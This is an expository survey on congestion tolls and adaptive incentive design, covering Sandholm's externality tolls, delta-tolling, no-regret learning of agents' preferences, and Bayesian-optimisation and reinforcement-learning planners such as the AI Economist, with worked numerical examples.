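In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002), the economist William Sandholm studied tolls that always equal the externality of the current traffic on the road. His drivers gradually change routes, or decide to stay at home, by any process in which choices that leave drivers better off tend to gain users. He proved that they reach the efficient traffic pattern from any starting point. The planner does not have to know how much each driver values the trip.

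Pigou's two roads illustrate the reason. Without a toll, drivers who improve their own trips lower the function x²/2 + (1 − x), not the total travel time. With a toll of x on the congestible road, each driver there bears 2x in travel time and toll combined, and the function becomes x² + (1 − x). This is the total travel time, so drivers who improve their own trips now also reduce the total.

Sandholm's toll responds at once, like an update with b = 1, but it does not swing between 0 and 1 because his drivers switch a few at a time, whereas all the drivers in the example adjusted overnight. If traffic in the example had moved only halfway to its new equilibrium each day, the toll would have settled at 0.5 even with b = 1. Either the toll or the traffic has to change gradually to prevent the swings, and the designer controls only the toll.

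Once traffic has settled, the planner can also freeze the toll at its current level. Sandholm showed that traffic then returns to the efficient pattern after a disturbance. But a frozen toll cannot follow changes in demand, which was the reason for adjusting it.

Choosing a departure time is harder to model than choosing a route. A driver who leaves early delays those behind her, but they do not delay her, so the game is not a potential game and traffic without tolls may never settle. Sandholm (2005), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, proved that charging the current externality creates a potential game even in this case. His proof that people then reach the efficient outcome from any starting point also requires the total of the payoffs that depend on everyone's behaviour to be concave, which roughly means that each increase in crowding does more harm than the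 last. He showed that this holds in his models of roads with one or several departure times, a computer network and pollution.

He also compared the toll with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which people report what their choices are worth to them and the planner assigns everyone an action. Both lead to the same payments at equilibrium. But the mechanism requires the planner to collect the reports, calculate the assignment and punish anyone who disobeys it, while tolls only require the planner to post prices.

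### Delta-tolling

All these schemes need the slope of the delay curve, which a city may not know for every road. Delta-tolling uses measured travel times instead. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the delay on a road (the measured time t minus the empty-road time T) is proportional to the fourth power of traffic, so traffic times slope is four times the delay. The marginal-cost toll is therefore 4 · (t − T), which the city can calculate without knowing the road's capacity or counting its cars. The road that took 11.5 minutes instead of 10 has a delay of 1.5 minutes and, as before, a toll worth 6 minutes.

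Sharon and colleagues set the new toll to a weighted average of the old toll and β · (t − T), where β is 4 if the formula holds. This is the externality update, but it measures the externality differently. R, the weight on the new measurement, serves the same purpose as b. They chose R to stop the toll from swinging between 0 and 1 on Pigou's roads and from jumping whenever a traffic light turns red.

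Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Network-wide adaptive tolling for connected and automated vehicles*, proved that if the tolls stop changing, they produce optimal traffic, provided that demand is constant, the formula holds and β matches its exponent. They did not prove that the tolls stop changing, so the evidence for that comes from simulations on road networks from Sioux Falls and downtown Austin. One simulator applies the formula directly, and the other moves cars through the streets over time and lets queues spill back into other roads. The table gives the average travel time in minutes.

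| Network and simulator | No tolls | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, formula | 20.74 | 20.09 | 19.98 | 19.95 | 19.96 |
| Austin, formula | 21.92 | 21.81 | 21.79 | 21.78 | 21.79 |
| Sioux Falls, queues | 24.74 | 20.28 | 20.08 | 19.92 | 20.26 |
| Austin, queues | 20.67 | 16.06 | 15.64 | 15.82 | 17.39 |

In the formula simulator, tolls with β = 4 reached the optimum after 11 updates in Sioux Falls and 27 in Austin. They saved little time, because selfish routing added only about 4% to travel time in Sioux Falls and less than 1% in Austin. Tolls saved much more in simulations with queues, probably because a toll that keeps a road below capacity also keeps its queue from blocking other roads. There, they cut travel time by 19% in Sioux Falls and 24% in Austin. Sharon and colleagues report these gains as 24% and 32%, but they appear to have divided the time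 saved by the travel time with tolls rather than without them.

The choice of β mattered less than one might expect, and Pigou's example suggests why. If a designer mistakenly doubles the slope and charges 2x, a third of drivers take the narrow road. If the designer halves the slope, two thirds do. The average time is 0.778 in both cases, so either toll still removes 89% of the avoidable delay.

The choice of R mattered more. In the queue simulator, values near 1 made tolls oscillate and left drivers worse off than with no tolls, while values too close to 0 had hardly any effect. The best value was about 0.0001. Even with such a small value, the toll adapts within the rush hour because the simulator moves in steps of a few seconds.

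These results assume that every car sees every toll, reconsiders its route at each junction and never changes its departure time. Navigation software might come close to the first two. In an earlier simulation of individual vehicles, Sharon, Hanna and colleagues found savings of up to 35% over no tolls and up to 17% over the best existing scheme. They also found that tolls proven optimal in theory were not always optimal in the simulation.

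### Drivers who value time differently

Adding up minutes treats everyone's time as equally valuable. If some people's time is worth more, the externality depends on who is on the road as well as how many, and a traffic counter measures only how many.

Knowing who is on each road does not guarantee the optimum either. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) considers two identical roads, each with a delay equal to its share of traffic. Half the drivers value time at 0.5 and half at 1.5. The optimum puts 5/12 of all drivers, including most of the high-value ones, on one road and the rest on the other. The total cost is then 0.479, compared with 0.5 if each group splits evenly. But when the designer charges the exact current externality, the even split is also an equilibrium, and traffic can approach it from some starting points. Those starting points form a thin set,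 so random variation would probably push real traffic off it.

Fujishima proposes that the designer instead assume each road already has its optimal mix of drivers, and set the toll from the traffic count. In this two-road, two-group case, the toll brings traffic to the chosen optimum from any starting mix. The proof assumes that a route gains users in proportion to how much better than average it is for them. The designer also has to know how drivers' values of time are distributed, for example from wage data.

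### Small numbers of drivers

The guarantees for road traffic assume so many drivers that each is negligible. With a finite number, the game is an atomic congestion game, and tolls cannot always remove the inefficiency. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, note that even the tolls with the lowest possible price of anarchy can leave equilibria far from optimal. For whole drivers, the marginal-cost toll on a road with x cars is

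(x − 1) · (ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)),

the delay that the last car adds to each of the others.

A small example shows how this toll can keep drivers on slow routes. Two drivers share a north road and a south road, and each road takes as many minutes as it has cars. The first driver can take the north road directly, or the south road followed by a lane that takes 2 minutes. The second can take the south road directly, or the north road followed by another 2-minute lane. If both go direct, each trip takes 1 minute. If both take the detour, each trip takes 3. A driver who then switches alone to her direct road shares it with the other driver, so her trip takes 2 minutes and the toll adds the equivalent of 1 more. Her total is still 3, so both outcomes are equilibria. Without the toll, either driver would leave the detour.

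In this example, each driver on a detour would do exactly as well by switching. Hill and colleagues prove that this is true of every worst case, for any toll that depends only on a road's own traffic and scales in proportion to its delay function. They conclude that such equilibria are fragile and probably rare. If one driver tries the direct route, the other does better by going direct too, and both reach the optimum.

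Drivers can have a stronger reason to stay in a less extreme equilibrium. If each lane takes 1.9 minutes instead of 2, a driver who switches alone loses 0.1 minutes, so the detours are stable, and they still take 2.9 times as long as the direct routes. If each lane takes 1 minute, a driver who switches alone loses a full minute, but the detours take only twice as long as the direct routes. Hill and colleagues calculated limits on this trade-off for games with eight drivers, with no toll and with three kinds of toll. In every case, the more the drivers preferred their equilibrium choices, the closer the equilibrium had to be to the optimum.

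## Learning incentives when the agents' preferences are unknown

The externality update works only if the designer can calculate the agents' costs at their current behaviour, and often it can't. A city can count the cars on a bridge without knowing how much each driver minds a detour, and a utility can read a household's meter without knowing how much the household would dislike cooking later. If the designer also has no simulator, it has to change the incentive on the live system and infer the agents' preferences from how they respond.

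Suppose a city wants 500 cars an hour on a bridge and assumes that each extra unit of toll deters the same number of drivers. It charges 2 and counts 800 cars an hour, then charges 3 and counts 700. The drivers' sensitivity is therefore 100 cars per unit of toll, so the toll that brings traffic down to 500 is 2 + (800 − 500)/100 = 5.

Now suppose that this is the true response, but that the second count is off by 20 cars because of the weather.

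| Second count | Estimated sensitivity | Next toll | Cars at that toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 120 | 4.50 | 550 |
| 700 | 100 | 5.00 | 500 |
| 720 | 80 | 5.75 | 425 |

An error of 20 cars makes the city miss its target by 50 or 75 cars, because the city extrapolates from two tolls that are close together. If it had tried tolls of 2 and 6 instead, it would have missed by at most 16 cars with the same error.

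### Probing and exploiting

Probing, or exploration, means changing an incentive to learn about the agents' preferences. Exploitation means using the incentive that looks best on the current estimate of those preferences. The two conflict because the most informative incentives are usually not the best ones for the system.

If the city knew that each unit of toll deters 100 cars, it could work out the right toll from a single count at any toll, and an error of 20 cars in that count would leave traffic only 20 cars off target. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) makes the same point about sellers, who do not need to experiment with prices if they know how strongly customers react to them. A seller who does not know this learns at a rate that depends on the prices it chooses.

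A designer who always chooses the incentive that currently looks best may never learn the agents' preferences. Suppose the operator of a car-charging station wants to maximise revenue and thinks that two demand curves are equally likely, 12.5 − 1.5p and 7.5 − 0.5p. Their average is 10 − p, so the best price appears to be 5. At that price both curves predict sales of 5, so the operator never learns which is right. It keeps earning 25 a day, although it could earn 26 by charging 4.17 if the first curve is right, or 28 by charging 7.5 if the second is. Economists call this incomplete learning. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) cites a proof by McLennan that it can happen even when the seller may choose any price in a continuous range.

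Exploitation alone often works, though. If the city in the example charges 5.75, counts 425 cars and fits a line to all three counts, its next toll is 5.04. *An online learning approach to dynamic pricing for demand response* (2014) simulated electricity pricing 10,000 times with shifting demand. A rule that always set prices from its current best estimate did worse on average than the paper's own method, because of errors at the beginning. In a few extreme runs, the rule lost track of the best prices in the first few days.

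Researchers measure how much a designer loses while learning by the designer's regret, the total amount by which its results fall short of what it would have achieved had it known the agents' preferences from the start. A driver's regret compares her trips with the best single route. The designer's method is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero. The station operator's method is not no-regret, because it loses at least 1 every day. A city that probed on one day in ten forever would also fail, so a no-regret designer has to keep probing, but less and less often.

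### Inferring private costs from behaviour

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, give a rule for when to probe. Each agent chooses a quantity, such as its evening electricity use, to minimise its private cost plus the planner's charge. The private cost may depend on the other agents' quantities too. The planner does not know the private costs, but it knows the social cost, so it can work out the quantity xᵢ† that it wants from agent i and the payment uᵢ† that it wants to collect at that point. It charges

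pᵢ · xᵢ + (uᵢ† − pᵢ · xᵢ†),

which is a rate per unit plus a fixed amount. If uᵢ† is zero and the rate is positive, a household on target pays nothing, one above its target pays, and one below it receives money. The agent stays at the target only if the rate cancels its marginal private cost there, so the right rate is minus that marginal cost. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that this charge is the lowest at every quantity among convex charges that depend only on the agent's own quantity and achieve the same target and payment.

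The bridge shows how the planner estimates the costs. Treat the drivers as one agent, and let x be the traffic in hundreds of cars. They respond to a toll p with x = 10 − p, which means that their marginal private cost is x − 10. At the target of 5 this is −5, so the right rate is 5. The planner assumes only that the marginal cost has the form θ₀ + θ₁x, with unknown weights. At equilibrium, marginal cost plus toll is zero, so each observation gives one equation:

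θ₀ + 8θ₁ + 2 = 0 and θ₀ + 7θ₁ + 3 = 0.

The solution is θ₁ = 1 and θ₀ = −10. When there are more observations than unknowns, the planner uses least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors in these equations. The planner leaves out any round in which an agent is at the limit of its range, such as a household that has already switched everything off, because the equation may not hold there.

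The planner then decides in each round whether to probe. It keeps an information matrix, which adds up what the probing rounds have shown about the weights, and measures its uncertainty by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix's inverse. For the bridge, this measure is 115 after tolls of 2 and 3 but only about 5 after tolls of 2 and 6. In round t, the planner probes with a random rate if the uncertainty is above 1/(tᵞ · ln t), where γ is a setting between 1/2 and 1. Otherwise it charges the rate that its current estimate implies. The threshold keeps falling, so the planner keeps returning to probing, at longer intervals.

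The estimate converges to the true weights only if the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix grows faster than ln t. This eigenvalue measures how much the planner knows about the combination of weights that the data reveal least. Earlier methods usually required persistent excitation, under which the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The planner then has to keep probing at a steady rate and accept the losses that probing causes.

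### How fast the planner learns

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the squared error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as t^(−γ), and that regret grows no faster than tᵞ · ln t. The best setting for regret is γ = 1/2, while a higher γ gives better estimates but needs more probing. At γ = 1/2, the number of probing rounds is proportional to √t · ln t. If the constant were 1, the planner would probe in 46 of the first 100 rounds, 921 of the first 10,000 and about 13,800 of the first million.

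These rates are slower than they look. Ten thousand daily rounds take 27 years, and shorter rounds give the agents less time to settle. The regret is also a sum of squared gaps in social cost, so the bound guarantees only that the average gap itself shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4).

The researchers tested the rule on three simulated agents whose costs depended on one another. The right incentives were subsidies of 6.375 per unit for two agents and 0.375 for the third. In ten runs, the errors and the average regret fell at about the predicted rates. They then gave two agents costs that no polynomial matches exactly, while the planner still assumed polynomials. The planner's incentives settled close to the right ones but with a constant error, so more data does not correct a wrong assumption about the form of the costs.

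The size of the probes also matters. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, had earlier studied agents that do not affect one another. Average regret stayed almost flat throughout the simulation when the variance of the probes was only 0.5. But large probes may be hard to use in practice. Both papers draw the probing rates from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of a city's probing tolls would pay drivers to cross the bridge.

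Random shocks to behaviour also bias the estimated toll. The method fits the toll as a function of traffic, because this keeps the equations simple when agents affect one another. If the city alternates between tolls of 2 and 3, and traffic varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 cars, least squares wrongly attributes some of the random variation to the toll. It then arrives at a toll of 4.66 instead of 5, however many days of data the city collects. To remove this bias, Vasileiou and colleagues have the planner offer each probing incentive three times. Shocks on different trials are independent, so they average out when the planner multiplies the behaviour in one trial by the behaviour in another. The third trial only checks that the agents are far enough from the limits of their range. The proven rates stay the same.

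### When actions change later conditions

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions change a shared state. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the agents' actions, and each agent's cost depends on the square of the state's distance from the one it prefers and the square of its own effort. At the start of each season of play, the planner announces charges on the state and on each agent's actions. The agents respond with an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each commits to a plan for the whole season. The planner knows how actions change the state and observes every state and action with some noise, but it does not know which states the agents prefer or how much they mind effort.

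In season h, the planner calculates the charges as if its current estimate were correct and adds a random probe multiplied by h^(−γ), so the probes shrink over the seasons but never stop. Measurement noise would bias ordinary least squares, so the planner also subtracts the bias, which it can calculate only if it knows the variance of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the regret (the extra social cost) and the net budget (total charges minus total subsidies), each averaged over H seasons, go to zero as H grows. With full information, the planner can reach the social optimum with a net budget of exactly zero in every season, partly because each charge has a fixed part that does not affect behaviour. While it is still learning, the planner misjudges what the agents will do and therefore how much it will collect.

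This guarantee is weaker than a balanced budget. The average imbalance can go to zero while the total deficit keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of seasons, so a planner with a fixed reserve could still run out of money. The proof does show that the imbalance in each season shrinks, so the average is not small merely because large surpluses cancel large deficits. But it does not limit what any one agent pays.

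How fast the bounds on average regret and average budget shrink depends on n, the number of variables that describe the state. With the recommended probing rate, γ = 1/(4n + 2), the regret bound shrinks roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the budget bound as H^(−1/(4n+2)), where H is the number of seasons. With two state variables, halving the regret bound takes about 32 times as many seasons, and halving the budget bound takes about 1,000 times as many. These are worst-case bounds, so actual regret and budget may fall faster.

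In the paper's simulation, three countries pollute two bodies of water, and an international planner sets monthly subsidies for cleaning up. The planner's estimates kept improving when it probed, but without probing they stalled at a much larger error. Regret and the net budget approached zero. The probes shrank only as h^(−0.03), so after 1,000 months they would still have been 81% of their original size.

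### Tolls from traffic counts alone

A road authority usually sees total traffic rather than each driver's choices. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets tolls without estimating preferences. The city raises the toll on a road in proportion to the traffic above its capacity, and lowers it, but never below zero, when traffic is below capacity. If the bridge has a capacity of 500 and the city adds 0.005 to the toll for each excess car, the toll goes from 2 to 3.5, 4.25, 4.63 and 4.81, and approaches 5. The city never learns how sensitive drivers are to the toll, but it does need to choose a suitable increment per car, because if drivers were four times as sensitive, the same rule would swing between two tolls forever.

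The model assumes that travel times are constant up to capacity. The efficient toll is then zero on roads with spare room. On other roads it is just high enough to keep traffic at capacity, so the drivers who gain most from the road use it. Drivers' destinations and values of time vary randomly from day to day. Jalota and colleagues prove that over T days both the expected regret and the excess traffic grow no faster than √T, and that no method can guarantee slower growth in regret. But their measure of excess traffic lets quiet days offset busy ones, and the model leaves out the delay that excess cars cause. In a simulation of the Sioux Falls network, the rule did better than fixed tolls based on average values of time, and than a rule that always moved tolls by $0.10.

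Fujishima's scheme also uses only total traffic, and sets tolls as if each road already had its optimal mix of drivers. But the planner has to know in advance the drivers' values of time, the size of each group and how delay depends on traffic.

In his example of two identical roads, one of the optimal arrangements puts all the drivers who value time at 0.5 and a sixth of those who value it at 1.5 on road A, so the average value of time there is 0.643. Everyone on road B values time at 1.5. The tolls are therefore 0.643 times the traffic on A and 1.5 times the traffic on B. If each group starts out evenly split, the tolls are 0.32 and 0.75, although the true externality is 0.5 on both roads. The lower toll on A moves drivers there, and the tolls become correct only at the optimum, where they are 0.375 and 0.625. The planner never revises the values of time, so an error in the wage data behind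 them would stay in the tolls.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What the planner knows | What it observes | Agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileiou and colleagues | The social cost and the general form of private costs | Each agent's action | Nash equilibrium in every round |
| Zhang and colleagues | The social cost, how actions change the state, and the variance of the noise | The state and each agent's actions, with noise | Open-loop Nash equilibrium in every season |
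| Jalota and colleagues | Road capacities | Total traffic on each road | Each driver takes the cheapest option every day |
| Fujishima | Delay functions, values of time and group sizes | Total traffic on each road | Drivers gradually move to better routes |

Only Fujishima allows for drivers who are still adjusting, and his proof covers two groups and two roads. The equilibrium assumption matters most for a designer who infers preferences from behaviour. Suppose drivers on the bridge move only halfway to their new equilibrium on the first day of a new toll. When the toll rises from 2 to 3, the city counts 750 cars instead of the equilibrium count of 700, concludes that each unit of toll deters only 50 cars, and sets the next toll at 8. Traffic then falls towards 200 cars, below the target of 500. A designer should therefore keep each trial incentive in place until behaviour stops changing,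 and only then use the count. Even then, a large fleet operator might hold back its response on purpose to get a better price later.

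## Searching for incentives in a simulator

Testing a bad toll on a real bridge wastes drivers' time and money. If the designer can simulate the system, it can test far more tolls without affecting real drivers. Mguni and colleagues built their 2019 method on this idea. The designer needs to know what the agents want, or have a good approximation of it, and needs a simulator that shows how their actions change the system. The designer does not need a formula for its own score, because it can measure the score in each simulation.

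### Two loops

In the inner loop, simulated agents learn to respond to one fixed incentive. The outer loop uses the result to choose the next incentive.

1. Choose a first value of w, the numbers that determine the incentive, and give every simulated agent a starting strategy.
2. Let the agents act for a while. Each agent sees only its own reward, including the toll or bonus.
3. Have each agent estimate the total reward it can expect from each state, and shift its strategy towards the actions that do better than expected.
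4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strategies settle.
5. Record w and the designer's score.
6. Use all the recorded scores to choose the next w, reset the agents, and go back to step 2. When the budget of trials runs out, keep the w with the best score.

Steps 2 to 4 are multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn at once by trial and error in a shared environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that an agent can treat the others as part of its environment only if their strategies are frozen. When everyone learns at once, the problem each agent is solving keeps changing. The incentive needs to stay fixed while they learn, because a moving toll would add another source of change.

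Stopping the inner loop too early gives the designer the wrong score. With a flat toll of 0.3 on Pigou's narrow road, traffic settles with 70% of drivers on that road and an average travel time of 0.79. If training stops while 90% are still on it, the designer records 0.91 and may reject a good toll.

### Bayesian optimisation

Each trial takes a full training run, so the outer loop can usually run only tens or hundreds of them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and a standard error for every incentive, including untried ones. It assumes that similar incentives have similar scores, so the standard error is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.

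The search then needs a rule for choosing the next trial. Mguni and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the designer wants a low travel time, the best so far is b, and the model predicts m with standard error s, then

expected improvement = (b − m) · F(z) + s · f(z), with z = (b − m)/s,

where F is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and f is its density. The first term favours incentives that look good, and the second favours those the model knows little about.

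Suppose a city has tried flat tolls of 0, 0.3 and 1 on Pigou's narrow road and found average times of 1, 0.79 and 1. In the city's model before the trials, average times were about 0.9, give or take 0.1, and the times at two tolls d apart had a correlation of exp(−(d/0.4)²).

| Toll | Predicted time | Standard error | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.853 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.763 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
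| 0.45 | 0.765 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.6 | 0.822 | 0.070 | 0.015 |

The model predicts the lowest time at a toll of 0.4, but 0.45 has a higher expected improvement because the prediction there is less certain. A trial at 0.45 gives a time of 0.7525, close to the best possible time of 0.75. The city has almost found the right toll in four trials without using the delay function.

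### Sixteen tolls in Melbourne

Real problems have more numbers to set and noisier simulators. Gu, Waller and Saberi (2019), in *Surrogate-based toll optimization in a large-scale heterogeneously congested network*, searched for tolls in a simulator of Melbourne's morning peak with 4,375 road links. Drivers in the city centre paid one rate for distance and another for delay. Both rates could change every quarter of an hour from 8 to 10 a.m., so there were 16 rates to set. The goal was to keep the density of traffic in the centre near the level at which the most cars get through. Instead of learning by MARL, the simulated drivers chose routes partly at random, with cheaper and quicker routes more likely, and 30% of them could change route on the way.

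The search used 100 trials. The researchers spread the first 37 over the range of possible tolls and let expected improvement choose the other 63. They made three changes that are useful in other searches too:

- **Noise.** The fitted curve may pass near the trial results instead of exactly through them, so that it does not follow random errors in the simulation. This can make the search repeat a toll it has already tried, so they calculated the standard error in a way that sets it to zero at past trials.
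- **Limits on the tolls.** Rates in neighbouring quarter-hours could differ by at most a third of the allowed range.
- **Limits on the outcome.** In a second search, they also wanted to limit how unevenly congestion was spread. They fitted another model to predict the unevenness, and multiplied each expected improvement by the probability that the toll would meet the limit.

There is no general proof that such a search has found the best toll. Gu and colleagues watched the expected improvement fall towards zero, and tested the model by predicting each trial from the other 99. In 98 cases the result was within three standard errors of the prediction. One of the two exceptions was the run with no tolls, probably because its result was so bad that the search did not explore nearby tolls.

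The tolls from the first search cut average travel time by 29.5% in the centre but by only 1.4% across the whole network. Those from the second search, which limited unevenness, cut it by 21.6% and 2.5%. The designer's target covered only the centre, which has 282 of the links, so the tolls that scored best on it were not the best for the whole network.

*Simulation-based Optimization of Toll Pricing in Large-Scale Urban Networks* (Gu and Saberi, 2020) later compared four search methods on the same city. The first was Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, and the second was a controller that raises the toll when traffic is too dense and lowers it when there is room. The third divides the range of tolls into ever smaller boxes, and the fourth estimates a slope by changing all the tolls at random. With only two tolls to set, all four did about equally well, and the controller was the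 quickest. On a harder problem with many tolls and constraints, which the controller could not handle, the Gaussian process did best because it could filter out the simulator's noise. Bayesian optimisation is therefore worth the effort mainly when there are several numbers to set.

They also warn that tolls may change the density at which the most cars get through, so a designer who measured it without tolls may be aiming for the wrong density.

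### What the 2019 experiments found

Mguni and colleagues tested their method on two road networks. Each agent controls a flow of traffic that it can split among routes, like a firm directing its own fleet. Crossing a road costs one unit plus a congestion cost that rises more and more steeply as traffic grows. The planner's toll on each road is a polynomial of degree at most five in that road's traffic, and the search chooses the coefficients.

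The planner aims for an even flow over a chosen set of roads, not a low travel time. On Braess's network, the two goals coincide if the planner chooses the four original roads, because traffic can be equal on all four only if nobody uses the link between the routes. Without tolls, the agents sent all their traffic over the link, but the tolls that the search found spread it out again.

However, an even split of traffic does not always minimize average travel time. If the delay on Pigou's narrow road is x⁴ instead of x, an even split gives an average time of 0.53, while putting 67% of drivers on the narrow road gives 0.47. A designer who can measure travel time in the simulator should probably use it as the score.

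The second network was a part of London with 8 nodes and 13 edges. After 150 outer iterations, the search had chosen three edges to toll (the text calls them nodes in one place). The agents trained for about 6,000 iterations under each incentive, or roughly 900,000 in all. The sum of their rewards was clearly higher than without tolls. Mguni and colleagues call the result socially optimal, but they compare it only with the untolled network, not with a calculated optimum or with marginal-cost tolls, so the experiment doesn't show how much more improvement was possible.

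In the last experiment, 2,000 agents choose where to stand on a map. Each is rewarded for being near an attractive point and penalized for being in a crowd or moving. Training 2,000 agents against one another would be very slow, so the experiment uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the rest of a large population as one average agent, and each agent responds only to the density of the crowd. The designer wants the crowd to match a target distribution and scores each incentive by the KL divergence between the crowd's distribution and the target.

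Over four runs, the divergence fell almost to zero when the agents moved once. The researchers attribute the small remainder to approximating the crowd's density with a Gaussian curve. They also tried a target that changed over three time steps, and the crowd followed it. The rewards in this experiment are invented, so the designer knows exactly what the agents want. Later studies applied the same method to taxi fleets with real trip data.

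### Where the proofs hold

Mguni and colleagues support the method with several proofs, but two of the results are overstated. The first is that if the original game is a potential game, it is still one after the designer adds the incentive. This matters because the guarantees that MARL reaches an equilibrium apply to potential games. The proof adds the payment Θ to the game's shared function. This works if every agent receives the same payment, because when one agent changes its action, its own reward and the shared function then change by the same amount.

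Most tolls and bonuses affect only the agent who pays or receives them, and such incentives can turn a potential game into one that is not. Suppose two drivers choose between the centre and the suburb and earn the same everywhere. This is a potential game, with any constant function as its potential. The designer then pays the first driver 1 for being in the same zone as the second, and pays the second driver 1 for being in a different zone from the first. Wherever they are, one of them gains by moving. These moves form a cycle, so no shared function can increase with every move. The learners may cycle too, and the designer would then score whatever they were doing when training stopped.

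A one-shot potential game remains a potential game under individual payments that depend only on each agent's own action. It also remains one under a toll that everyone on a road pays and that depends only on the number of cars there, if each driver picks a single route, because the toll then acts like extra delay. In a Markov game, a payment for an agent's own action may not preserve this property if it also depends on the state, because other agents can then change the payment's value.

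The second claim is that equilibria vary continuously with w, so that a small change in the incentive leads to a small change in behaviour. This is false even for one agent with two actions. In the earlier example, a driver can earn 20 in the centre or 10 in the suburb. As the bonus for the suburb passes 10, the driver switches to the suburb and the platform's score jumps from 0 to almost 5.

The proof shows that a small change in the bonus changes the agent's reward only a little. This holds here, since the driver gets 20 at a bonus of 9.99 and 20.01 at a bonus of 10.01. But two strategies with nearly equal rewards can be completely different, so the agent's behaviour can still change abruptly. With several agents, even the rewards can jump. In the example of the two drivers who do well in the suburb only if both go there, raising one driver's bonus from 8.99 to 9.01 can bring both there,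 which raises the other driver's earnings from 14 to 20.

The weaker claim that a best incentive exists still holds under three conditions. The possible values of w must form a closed and bounded set, the rewards and the designer's score must vary continuously with w and the agents' strategies, and when an incentive has several equilibria, the agents must play the one that is best for the designer. To see this, take a sequence of incentives, each paired with an equilibrium, whose scores approach the best possible score. Some subsequence of these pairs converges. No agent can gain by switching strategy in any of the pairs, so by continuity none can gain at the limit, which is therefore an equilibrium with the best possible score. If the agents may play an equilibrium that is worse for the designer, there may be no best incentive, as with the weak Stackelberg solution.

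Jumps in the score also make the search harder, because a Gaussian process assumes that nearby incentives have similar scores. It smooths over the jump, and the best incentive often lies right at the edge. The 2019 paper's bound on the designer's loss from using a short power series is also unreliable here, because it depends on derivatives of the score that do not exist at a jump.

When simulated agents choose partly at random, like the Melbourne drivers, the score changes smoothly with the incentive instead of jumping. For example, if the lone driver goes to the suburb with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 10)/0.1)), where w is the bonus, raising w from 10 to 10.01 raises the probability from 50% to 52.5%. The score reflects real behaviour only if the amount of randomness is realistic.

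### Planners that learn

Bayesian optimisation suits a designer who wants a few numbers that stay fixed while the agents respond. Sometimes the designer wants a rule instead, such as a toll that depends on the weather, the time and the queues on twenty roads. A neural network representing such a rule has thousands of weights, usually too many for Bayesian optimisation. The planner can then itself be a reinforcement learner that chooses the incentive, receives the designer's score as its reward and learns over many simulated periods. This needs a fast simulator, because reinforcement learning uses far more data than Bayesian optimisation.

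The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which designs income taxes. Like tolls, these modify agents' rewards. In its small simulated economies, agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket. The planner can see trades but not how skilled each agent is. Each agent receives an equal share of the revenue.

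Training both levels together is unstable, because every change in the taxes changes what the agents should do, and every change in their behaviour changes which taxes are best. To reduce this instability, Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced first the costs of working and then the taxes, because agents that lose heavily at the start may stop exploring. They also kept the early taxes highly random, so that the agents learned how to respond to almost any tax before the planner began to optimise the taxes. The agents learn one strategy that takes the tax as an input, so they don't have to be retrained from scratch in an inner loop for each new tax.

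In a one-step economy with 100 agents, the planner found nearly the same taxes as Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner's taxes raised the sum of utilities, weighted towards low earners, by over 8% compared with the formula, and the product of equality and productivity by over 12%. With ten agents, the gains were over 2% and 8.6%.

The formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, and the gains are measured against that version. The regression misses how agents affect one another. When the tax on the top earner rises, that agent buys less wood and stone, so prices fall and poorer agents earn less even though their own tax rate has not changed.

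High earners also learned to lower their taxes by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. This worked because the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes. The researchers did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income. The planner's schedule still ranked first, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking depends on how the designer measures welfare and on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for real policy.

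Later planners use language models. In Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, a small language model plays the tax planner and 100 workers, whose incomes follow US census data. The planner reads a summary of past taxes and results and proposes changes, without any training of its weights. The researchers varied how many steps the workers had to adapt before the planner could change the taxes again:

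| Steps between tax changes | Share of the best welfare reached |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The runs with short intervals were also shorter overall, but each allowed about 23 to 47 tax changes, so the time workers had to adapt is the more likely explanation. Their rewards stopped improving after about 120 steps, where the results in the table also level off. A designer can find the right length for an inner loop by plotting the agents' rewards and seeing when they flatten.

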